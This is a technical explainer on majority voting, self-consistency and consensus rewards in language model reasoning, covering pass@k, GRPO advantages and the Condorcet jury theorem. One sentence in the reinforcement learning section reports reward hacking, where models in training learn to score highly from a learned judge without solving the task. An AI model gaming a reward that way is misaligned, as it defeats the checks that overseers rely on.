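# Majority Votes and Consensus Rewards in Language Model Reasoning

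## Sampling answers, counting them and rewarding them

Majority voting in language models means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most frequent answer as the right one. Researchers call this method self-consistency. A consensus reward uses the same count in training by rewarding responses that agree with the majority, so a model can train on questions without an answer key. Both methods use an answer's frequency as a proxy for its correctness, which works when the model's mistakes are spread over many different answers but fails when they are concentrated on one.

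Suppose a recipe takes 3/4 of a cup of sugar for 12 biscuits, and a small model is asked how many cups 8 biscuits need. The reference answer, or gold label, is 1/2. The model answers ten times, starting afresh each time, and gives 1/2, 9/8, 0.5, 2/3, 1/2, 9/8, 5/12, 0.5, 9/8 and 2/3. Each complete response is called a sample, or rollout. These answers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a leading model of 2026 would get this question right practically every time.

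### Why the ten samples differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A question therefore determines a probability distribution over responses, and each time the question is asked, the response is a new sample from that distribution.

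A setting called temperature controls how spread out the draws are. The software divides every score u by the temperature T before the conversion, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(u/T). Suppose a response so far ends with "multiply 3/4 by", and the next token is either 8/12, which leads to the right answer, or 12/8, which leads to 9/8. If their scores are 2 and 1, the right continuation has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the higher-scoring token is chosen every time and all ten responses come out the same. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p.

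The best temperature depends on how the samples will be used. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that one of its smaller models did best at 0.2 when it had a single attempt at each programming problem, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred attempts and needed only one success.

### From a response to an answer that can be counted

Most of each response is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model generates before its answer. For example, a response might read "8 is two thirds of 12, and two thirds of 3/4 is 1/2, so the answer is 1/2." Two correct responses may share hardly a sentence, so voting on whole responses is useless. Voting therefore uses only the final answer, a short string that a program extracts from the end of each response.

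The prompt usually prescribes a format that makes the final answer easy to extract. The prompt in *AIPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that a program can search for. A response that reaches the length limit before the box has no final answer, even if its reasoning is sound. Treating such responses as failures can harm training. In *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for reinforcement learning on mathematics, leaving truncated responses out of the update raised a model's score on a competition test from 30 to 36.

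The program then has to recognise equivalent forms of the same answer. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, point out that exact string matching rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and that researchers therefore use rule-based scripts to convert answers to a standard form. In the biscuit example, if each string is counted separately, 9/8 wins with three votes against two for 1/2 and two for 0.5, but if 1/2 and 0.5 are merged, 1/2 wins with four.

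| Final answer | Samples | Vote share | How the model got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 40% | correct working |
| 9/8 | 3 | 30% | multiplied by 12/8 instead of 8/12 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 20% | stopped at the ratio 8/12 |
| 5/12 | 1 | 10% | took off a third of a cup, not a third of the sugar |

The sampled majority is the most frequent answer among the samples drawn, even when its share is below one half, as it is here. On hard questions the share can be far lower. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average share of 16.6% for a small model's top answer on a set of competition problems. The sampled majority is an estimate of the population mode, the answer that would be most frequent with unlimited sampling. Here the lead is four votes to three, so another ten draws could easily put 9/8 in front.

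Some researchers avoid the merging problem by rewriting the questions. *DAPO* selected or rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model changed the question to ask for a + b + c.

### Frequency, confidence and correctness

An answer with a 40% vote share appeared in 40% of the samples. That frequency can differ from both the model's confidence in the answer and the probability that the answer is correct.

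How often an answer appears among the samples depends on the sampling settings. Near zero temperature, every sample is the same response, so its final answer has a share of 100% whether or not it is correct. That answer may not be the most common one at a higher temperature.

Confidence here means the probability that the model assigns to a particular response. The most probable single response may end in 9/8 even though 1/2 gets the most votes, because the correct working can be worded in many ways that split the probability between them. Counting final answers combines the probability of all the responses that reach the same answer.

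Neither quantity proves that an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues had a code-writing model produce 100 programs for each of 164 problems and compared ways of choosing one. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of confidence, solved 44.5%. Choosing one that passed the unit tests, small programs that check the output, solved 77.5%. Choosing by confidence was therefore better than taking a single sample, but on about a third of the problems it picked a faulty program when a working one was among the hundred.

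A model can reach a correct final answer through invalid reasoning. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that solves 2x + 4 = 10 by declaring x to be half of 10, then subtracting 2 from the resulting 5 to get the correct answer, 3. This solution would receive full marks under either a check on final answers or a vote.

### Pass@1, maj@n and pass@k

Three accuracy measures recur in this literature, each of which averages over all the questions in a test.

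Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. Since one sample gives a noisy estimate, researchers usually take several and average their scores; Zuo and colleagues use 16 in their main experiments. Four of the ten biscuit answers are correct, so pass@1 is 0.4.

Maj@n is the accuracy of the majority answer, meaning the most common one, among n samples (Xiao and Zhu call it Cons@k, for consensus). For one question and one batch of samples, it is either 1 or 0. Here the majority answer among the ten samples is 1/2, which is correct, so maj@10 is 1. Voting over fewer samples helps less. If we pick three of these ten at random and break ties at random, the majority answer is right 46% of the time.

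Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Given n samples of which c are correct, the estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. For the biscuits, n = 10 and c = 4, which gives pass@2 = 1 − 15/45 = 0.67 and pass@5 = 1 − 6/252 = 0.98. The more obvious formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which comes to 0.64 for two picks, is a biased estimate, as the same paper shows. The estimator also presupposes independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that instead feed it the test cases of a single program, as though each test were a fresh attempt.

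A user without an answer key can benefit from maj@n but not from pass@k, because someone has to know which of the k samples is correct. If two of the four correct samples had given 9/8 instead, pass@1 would drop to 0.2 and maj@10 to 0, because the correct answer would be outvoted. Pass@10 would still be 1, since two samples would still be correct.

### Reinforcement learning on scored samples

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and trains the model to make the better ones more likely. A verifiable reward is a score from checking a response against a gold label or with a program or proof checker, rather than from a second neural network trained to judge quality. DAPO uses a rule-based check because models in training tend to learn how to get high scores from a learned judge without solving the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

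The training loop, which Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sets out for practitioners, runs as follows:

1. Draw a group of responses to each question from the current model, often 8 or 16.
2. Score each response, for instance 1 if its final answer matches the gold label and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Then draw new responses from the adjusted model.

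In symbols, with r for the scores of one group, the advantages are

A = r − mean(r)

Four of the ten biscuit responses score 1 and six score 0, so the mean is 0.4. Subtracting the mean from each score gives each correct response an advantage of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so when a mistake in the sixth line leads to a wrong answer, training also makes the five good lines before it less likely. Subtracting the mean also adjusts for difficulty, because a correct response gets a larger advantage on a question the model usually gets wrong than on one it usually gets right.

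When every response in a group scores the same, the advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing to training. In Verma's first run, the model could not solve any of the problems, so the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. DAPO discards groups with identical scores and draws replacements. Adding this step to its other changes raised the model's score on the competition test from 42 to 50 points.

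This way of computing advantages comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice estimated the expected score with a second network of about the same size as the model, and GRPO uses the group's average in its place. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r)

For the biscuit question, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the advantages become +1.22 and −0.82. On a harder question with one correct response in ten, it is 0.3, and the correct response's advantage rises from +0.9 to +3. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. One reason to keep it, which Lambert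 (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that a rare success on a hard question may be exactly what the model should learn from.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far training moves the model. Clipping applies within a single update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than about 20% in the direction the advantage favours, the algorithm stops pushing it further. The KL penalty applies over the whole run. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The trainer computes it between the current model and a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, and subtracts a multiple of it from the objective, so a change that raises the reward helps only if the gain exceeds the added penalty. DeepSeekMath multiplies the divergence by 0.04.

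Many later reasoning models drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to produce long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. Lambert adds that rewards for reasoning had become harder to exploit than learned judges were. Lambert's reason depends on having a gold label, and does not obviously apply to a reward based on the model's own votes. In the biscuit example, a majority-vote reward would give all ten responses the scores they already have. Without the merging step, it would reward the three responses whose answer is 9/8.

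### The recurring benchmarks

Most experiments on voting and consensus rewards use a handful of question sets. The scores below are the pass@1 results that Zuo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, before they trained it further.

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems graded into five levels of difficulty (46.7%).
- AMC refers to problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of school contests (35.6%).
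- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the harder round that follows the AMC, with integer answers and 30 problems a year (12.9% on the 2024 papers).
- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions written to resist a web search, and its Diamond subset, the version most papers use, is multiple choice with four options (29.1%, where guessing would give 25%).
- DAPO-Math-17K, the DAPO training set, holds about 17,000 problems with integer answers, collected from competition websites.

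These tests are now largely too easy for leading models, but research on training methods still relies on them. *ReDiPPO* (2026), for example, trains on the DAPO set and tests on the AIME papers of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and *DAPO* therefore reports the average of 32 runs. Averaging reduces the random variation from sampling, but it does not make 30 problems representative of mathematics.

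## Self-consistency: choosing the answer that appears most often

The first researchers to prompt language models for step-by-step reasoning used greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token at every step and so yields one response per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced that single response with a vote. Their method has three steps:

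1. Show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses to the question.
3. Discard the reasoning, count the final answers and return the most frequent one.

In symbols, with aᵢ for the final answer of the i-th of m samples, the method returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when sample i's answer is a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

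Counting final answers in effect adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning paths r that lead from a question q to the same answer a:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r, a | q)

Statisticians call summing the probabilities of all the paths to an answer marginalisation. There are far too many possible paths to list, but sampling draws each one roughly in proportion to its probability, so an answer's share of the vote approximates this sum. Suppose ten correct paths have a probability of 4% each and one wrong path has 15%. The wrong path is the most likely single response, but the correct answer should win the vote by 40% to 15%.

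### The premise that errors scatter

In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, left out the second stop and answered 40. One sampled response subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both gave 25 as the answer.

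Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. There are several ways to reach the correct answer of 25, while mistakes can lead to many different numbers. This is an empirical claim about how models make mistakes, and counting votes doesn't guarantee that it holds. If most samples overlooked the second stop, the majority answer would be 40.

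### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four model families, drew 40 samples per question, and averaged the results over 10 runs. The table compares greedy decoding with the vote on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining several everyday facts).

| Model | GSM8K: greedy → vote (%) | StrategyQA: greedy → vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
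| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1 → 7.3 | 53.3 → 54.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1 → 27.7 | 65.4 → 67.8 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 → 74.4 | 75.3 → 81.6 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 → 78.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

The gains were generally larger on arithmetic than on commonsense questions, and on GSM8K the two strongest models gained the most. Voting can help only if some of the sampled answers are correct. UL2, for example, scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting.

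Varied reasoning mattered more than voting itself. Shuffling the worked examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times and taking a majority vote over one greedy response per order raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while a majority vote over 40 sampled responses raised it to 27.7%.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a later version of PaLM on GSM8K: 85.7% with greedy decoding, 82.9% with one randomly chosen sample and 90.4% with a vote over eight. The vote added 4.7 points over greedy decoding and 7.5 over the single sample. Most later papers compare maj@n with pass@1, which tends to make voting look better than it did in the 2022 tables.

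Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 40. Accuracy rose with more samples, but most of the improvement came early, and they recommended starting with 5 or 10 to limit computation. They also suggested fine-tuning a model on the answers it had chosen by majority vote, so that it would need to generate only one response afterwards.

On GSM8K, the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. A low share can therefore indicate that the answer is unreliable, even where voting adds little. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) shows this on tasks that require a series of actions. Voting over three runs added at most 2 points, because an early wrong action puts the rest of the run on the wrong path and the same mistake recurs. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models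 but left roughly 40% of the tasks unanswered. On 5.5% to 10% of tasks, the runs agreed on a wrong answer, which no agreement threshold can filter out.

### Weighted votes

A plain vote counts a careful derivation and a careless one equally. One refinement is to weight each response by the probability the model assigned to it. Wang and colleagues tried this with PaLM on GSM8K, where the plain vote scored 74.4%. Weighting by raw probability cut accuracy to 59.9%. Raw probability shrinks with every additional token, so this method favours short responses. Correcting for length brought accuracy back to 74.1%, because the corrected probabilities were nearly the same for all responses and the weights hardly mattered. Dividing each answer's weighted total by its number of votes, which removes the effect of frequency, lowered accuracy to 22.1%, far below greedy decoding.

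Newer confidence measures have done little better as weights. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, weighted 512 responses by the model's average confidence over all tokens, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the plain vote across 14 combinations of model and test. Discarding responses had larger effects. When they kept only the 10% of responses with the highest confidence near the end, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME 2025 but fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

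*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the broadest test, comparing seven weighting methods with the plain vote across eight model configurations and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

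Extra sampling provides more promising weights. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cuts off each response three quarters of the way through, has the model write a new ending and gives more weight to answers that reappear. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, correct answers reappeared 95.5% of the time and wrong ones 61.7%. At these rates, if a question had only two candidate answers and enough samples were drawn, the correct answer would win the weighted vote with more than 39% of the responses (0.617/(0.955 + 0.617)), compared with 50% for a plain vote. Across five models and four benchmarks, the method typically reached the plain vote's final accuracy with a fifth to a quarter of the tokens.

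### Why the vote stops improving while pass@k rises

Extra samples help only by making it more likely that the vote will pick the population mode, the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model in the biscuit example had just two answers, and gave the correct one, 1/2, in 60% of samples and 9/8 in the rest. A single sample would be right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 11 samples 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples 98% of the time. If the model instead gave the correct answer in only 40% of samples, a vote over 11 samples would be right 25% of the time and a vote over 101 only 2%. There would still be a 99.6% chance that at least one of 11 samples was correct.

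Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the general result. As samples accumulate, vote shares settle at the model's own answer probabilities, so maj@n on a test approaches the fraction of questions whose population mode is correct. Pass@k has a much higher limit. On a question where a single sample is correct with probability p, it equals

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which approaches 1 for any p above zero. On a question where the mode is wrong but p is above zero, more sampling therefore pushes pass@k towards 1 and the vote's accuracy towards 0.

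On hard tests, voting can reduce accuracy on many questions because the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for two small models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. A test average can hide these losses because gains on other questions offset them.

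The gap can be very wide. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 128 problems from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing a final answer by plain vote and by two methods that used a learned judge's scores. The best result among these three methods rose from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. On some problems, no more than 1% of the samples were correct. One correct sample is enough to raise pass@k, but it doesn't change which answer is most common.

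Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct responses to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those from problems it rarely solved. This suggests that most of these rare successes were not lucky guesses. Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA, where sixteen random guesses among four options include the correct one 99% of the time. A high pass@16 on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of ability.

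Bay and Yearick measured the same gap in 256 responses per question from a Llama model with one billion parameters. On MATH-500, pass@1 was about 27%. Majority-vote accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed, while pass@k rose to 88%. Only 20% of the questions had a correct answer in more than half of the samples. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came on questions that the model usually got wrong, where the correct answer still won because the wrong answers were scattered. The 2022 premise held for this model on many questions. On another 43% of the questions, the correct answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote.

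### Temperature changes the answer being estimated

The population mode depends on the model and the sampling temperature. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the model's answer distribution and studies how temperature affects that distribution. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but the vote became more accurate if it had enough samples to settle, with the best results often near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures also spread the votes over more answers, so identifying the most common one takes more samples. The best temperature is therefore lower when there are few samples.

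Li and colleagues turned this into a procedure. After the first five samples, their program compares the two leading vote shares. It lowers the temperature by 0.1 to concentrate the votes if the gap is clearly below a threshold, and raises it by 0.1 if the gap is clearly above. It repeats the check halfway through the sampling budget. The threshold for N samples is 1.16/√N, or 18 percentage points for 40 samples, and comes from a significance test of whether the current leader is the true mode. The test treats the two shares as independent, but each vote for one answer is a vote the other did not get, so the test understates how large a gap chance can produce.

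Adjusting the temperature helps mostly when the starting temperature is poor. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 38.7% when averaged over ten starting temperatures, but only from 40.8% to 41.0% at the best one.

### How much voting adds to recent reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of thought, still benefit from majority voting on hard tests. Fu and colleagues compared pass@1 with a vote over 512 samples for several open models from 2025, including an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

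| Model | AIME 2025: pass@1 → maj@512 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 76.9 → 82.3 | 58.1 → 69.6 | 62.8 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 → 80.1 | 51.9 → 63.3 | 68.9 → 72.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 → 97.0 | 78.9 → 92.9 | not listed |

These gains take a lot of computation. Raising another model, Qwen3-8B, from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 additional responses per question and 100 million additional tokens. Far fewer samples would probably achieve most of the improvement, since *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) also found that voting levels off quickly on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

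On easier tests, a strong model makes few errors for self-consistency to correct. Loo reports in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 responses, at about 15 times the cost. A weaker Gemini model declined slightly beyond 15 samples, but Loo's tests were small, and the decline may be due to the second model used to pick the most consistent answer.

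A small gain in accuracy can remove a large share of errors. In Althoubi's experiments on MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models, which started between 94.8% and 96.4%, and by 3.5 points for other models, which started between 84.4% and 90.2%. In both groups, the vote removed about a quarter of the errors.

However, room for improvement does not fully explain how much a model gains from voting. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Voting raised the scores of three open models by 8.5 to 10.4 points and lowered the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 84.8%, by half a point. But GPT-4o mini gained only 2.4 points, even though it started at 65.9%, in the same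 range as the open models.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied the errors that remain after majority voting. They gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition questions, some from AIME 2026. The majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect method of choosing among the existing responses would fix fewer than half of the errors. More reasoning from the same model didn't help much either. Ma and Zhang drew eight further responses and changed the answer only if at least five of them agreed on a different one, which happened rarely, and never when they raised the threshold to seven.

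### When answers are hard to count

Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Two good summaries of a report will almost never match word for word, so each summary gets only one vote. Questions with several acceptable answers cause a subtler problem. If a model is asked for a prime number between 100 and 200, its correct samples may be divided among 21 primes while its wrong samples all give 119 (7 × 17), which could then win the vote.

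Programs are hard to vote on because two programs that do the same thing can look quite different. The usual solution is to run every sampled program on the same inputs, group the programs whose outputs match, and pick one from the largest group. This requires test inputs but no expected outputs. It works poorly when there are too few inputs to tell a faulty program from a sound one, or when a task allows more than one valid output. The latter is common in programming contests. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 contest problems, some solutions listed as correct in the dataset failed its tests, partly because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several. Grouping programs by exact output would split the votes of correct programs on such problems.

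Chen, Aksitov and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency, which removes the counting program. They paste all the sampled responses into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one. If a question asks for a list of names, every response might contain a different list, but the model can still pick the response whose names recur most often in the others.

With eight samples, this came close to exact counting where both methods applied. On GSM8K, the later PaLM model scored 90.2%, against 90.4% for the ordinary vote. On a test of writing database queries, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% without running any code, against 45.6% for grouping programs by their output. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of PaLM's free-form answers rated truthful rose from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. For summaries, scores for word overlap with a reference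 improved on both datasets, but a measure of similarity in meaning fell slightly on one.

The change replaces a count with the model's judgement, so the selected answer may not be the most frequent one, and the procedure yields no vote share to use as a warning. All the responses also have to fit into one prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when the number of samples went from 8 to 16, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty with long prompts and its imperfect counting. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) rejects such methods because the model's judgement alone may not be enough when outputs must obey formal rules, and adapts majority voting to structured outputs instead.

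When Chen, Aksitov and colleagues asked the model for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, word overlap with the reference rose by about another two points, though this way of choosing no longer depends on agreement between samples. On mathematics, where they could compare the model's choices directly with the ordinary majority vote, the model picked the same answer as the vote more often than it picked a correct one.

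## When the most frequent answer is the correct one

The classic argument that a majority is likely to be right comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. He imagined a jury choosing between two verdicts, one of them correct. He assumed that the jurors are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one juror's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both conditions hold and the jurors are equally competent, the majority is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

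In a majority vote over a language model's samples, the samples take the place of the jurors. They satisfy the independence condition better than any human jury could, but they satisfy the competence condition only on some questions.

### The jury theorem with two answers

Let each vote be right with probability p, and start with an odd number of votes, 2m − 1. Two more votes can change the result only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. If the wrong answer was ahead, the new votes correct the result, and if the right answer was ahead, they spoil it. Subtracting the chance of spoiling from the chance of correcting gives the change in the majority's accuracy:

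C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive, so the sign of 2p − 1 determines whether extra votes raise accuracy or lower it. They raise it when p is above one half and lower it when p is below. Going from one vote to three adds 4.8 percentage points at p = 0.6 and subtracts 4.8 points at p = 0.4. With eleven votes, as in the earlier two-answer biscuit example, accuracy is about 75% at p = 0.6 and 25% at p = 0.4.

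If half the questions on a test have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0.4, the product p(1 − p) is 0.24 for both halves. Each extra pair of votes then raises accuracy on the first half by exactly as much as it lowers accuracy on the second, so accuracy on the whole test is 50% for any odd number of votes.

If the values of p in the two halves are not symmetric around 0.5, the average accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. The table shows a test in which half the questions have p = 0.8 and half have p = 0.4.

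| Votes | Accuracy at p = 0.8 (%) | Accuracy at p = 0.4 (%) | Whole test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 35 | 62 |
| 5 | 94 | 32 | 63 |
| 11 | 99 | 25 | 62 |
| 101 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

The first few votes bring nearly all the gain on the easier half. Accuracy on the harder half falls more slowly than it rises on the easier half, but it keeps falling long after the easier half stops improving.

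Chen, Davis and colleagues observed this rise and fall in GPT-3.5 in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). They gave the model multiple-choice versions of four datasets, including high-school physics questions, TruthfulQA and GPQA, and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. On the physics questions, accuracy first rose with the number of votes and then declined. They call a question easy if the majority vote would settle on the correct answer given unlimited votes, and hard if it would settle on a wrong one. When they separated the two groups, accuracy kept rising on the easy questions and kept falling on the hard ones.

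For a two-answer test where the average rises and then falls, they also derive the best number of votes, K. With α for the fraction of easy questions, p₁ for the chance that a single sample is right on an easy question and p₂ for the same chance on a hard one, it is

K = 2 log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the test in the table, the formula gives 5.4, and five votes are best. But to use the formula, you need to know how many questions are hard, which requires gold labels for at least a sample of them. You cannot tell from the votes alone whether accuracy has already peaked.

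### More than two possible answers

A question with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers, so the correct one does not need more than half of the votes. It only needs more votes than each rival separately. Chen, Davis and colleagues turn this plurality condition into a measure of difficulty:

d = (probability of the most common wrong answer) − (probability of the correct answer)

As votes accumulate, the majority becomes correct if d is negative and wrong if d is positive. With only two possible answers, a negative d means that p is above one half, which is Condorcet's competence condition.

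Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Then d is −0.2, and a vote over 100 samples picks the correct answer more than 99% of the time. On another question, the model gives the correct answer 45% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 5%. A single sample is more likely to be correct here than on the first question, but d is +0.05, so a vote over 100 samples is right only about 30% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 5%.

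The biscuit question lies between these two cases. If the ten sampled answers matched the model's true probabilities, 1/2 would have 40% and 9/8 would have 30%, so d would be −0.1. The question would count as easy even though the model usually gets it wrong. Because the margin is narrow, 9/8 would still win about one in nine majority votes with 100 samples each. With 1,000 samples, it would almost never win.

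The answer format limits how far errors can scatter. On a yes-or-no question, every mistake gives the same wrong answer. On a four-option question, errors can spread over three wrong answers, so the correct answer needs more than 25% of the probability to be the most frequent. On a question with an open numerical answer, 10% can be enough. This may partly explain why self-consistency gained less on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers, than on GSM8K, though the two tests also differ in the kind of knowledge they require.

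### What independence does and does not provide

Samples from a language model are independent given the question, the prompt and the temperature, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The software draws each response with fresh random numbers, and no response can influence another. Human jurors' mistakes, by contrast, are linked because jurors read the same newspapers and argue with each other in the jury room.

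The sampled answers are independent, but they all come from the same distribution. With enough samples, the vote will find that distribution's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Li and colleagues tested the first half of this statement directly. They used a very large sample to find each question's most common answer, then measured how often votes with fewer samples picked the same one. The match rate approached 100% as the number of samples per vote grew.

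The problem can also be described as a failure of independence across a whole test rather than on a single question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 5% of the time on the other half. A single sample is right 50% of the time overall. But if the first sample for a question is correct, the second is correct with a probability of 90.5%, and if the first is wrong, that probability is only 9.5%. The errors look strongly linked because both samples come from the same model answering the same question. A model that was right 50% of the time on every question would have the same average accuracy and no such link.

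For this reason, average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well voting will work. Suppose a model scores 60% on a two-answer test. If p = 0.6 on every question, voting would take its score towards 100%. If it is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting would leave its score at 60%.

Replacing some of the samples with responses from other models changes the distribution, but different models may make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic answer checking, cites a measurement by Kohli of nine leading models judging other models' answers. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine carried about two votes' worth of independent information. By a common statistical formula, n votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so nine votes are worth two at a correlation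 of 0.44. Judging answers is a different task from producing them, but the result is a reason not to assume that different models' answers are independent.

### Two sources of error in a vote

A majority vote can be wrong because the model's most common answer is wrong, or because too few samples were drawn to find that answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first error population-majority bias and the second finite-rollout variation. They study majority answers used as training targets, but their analysis applies to any vote.

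Their derivation assumes two possible answers. For each question, let B be 1 if the population mode is wrong and 0 if it is correct, and let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the population mode. The probability U that the vote gives a wrong answer is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

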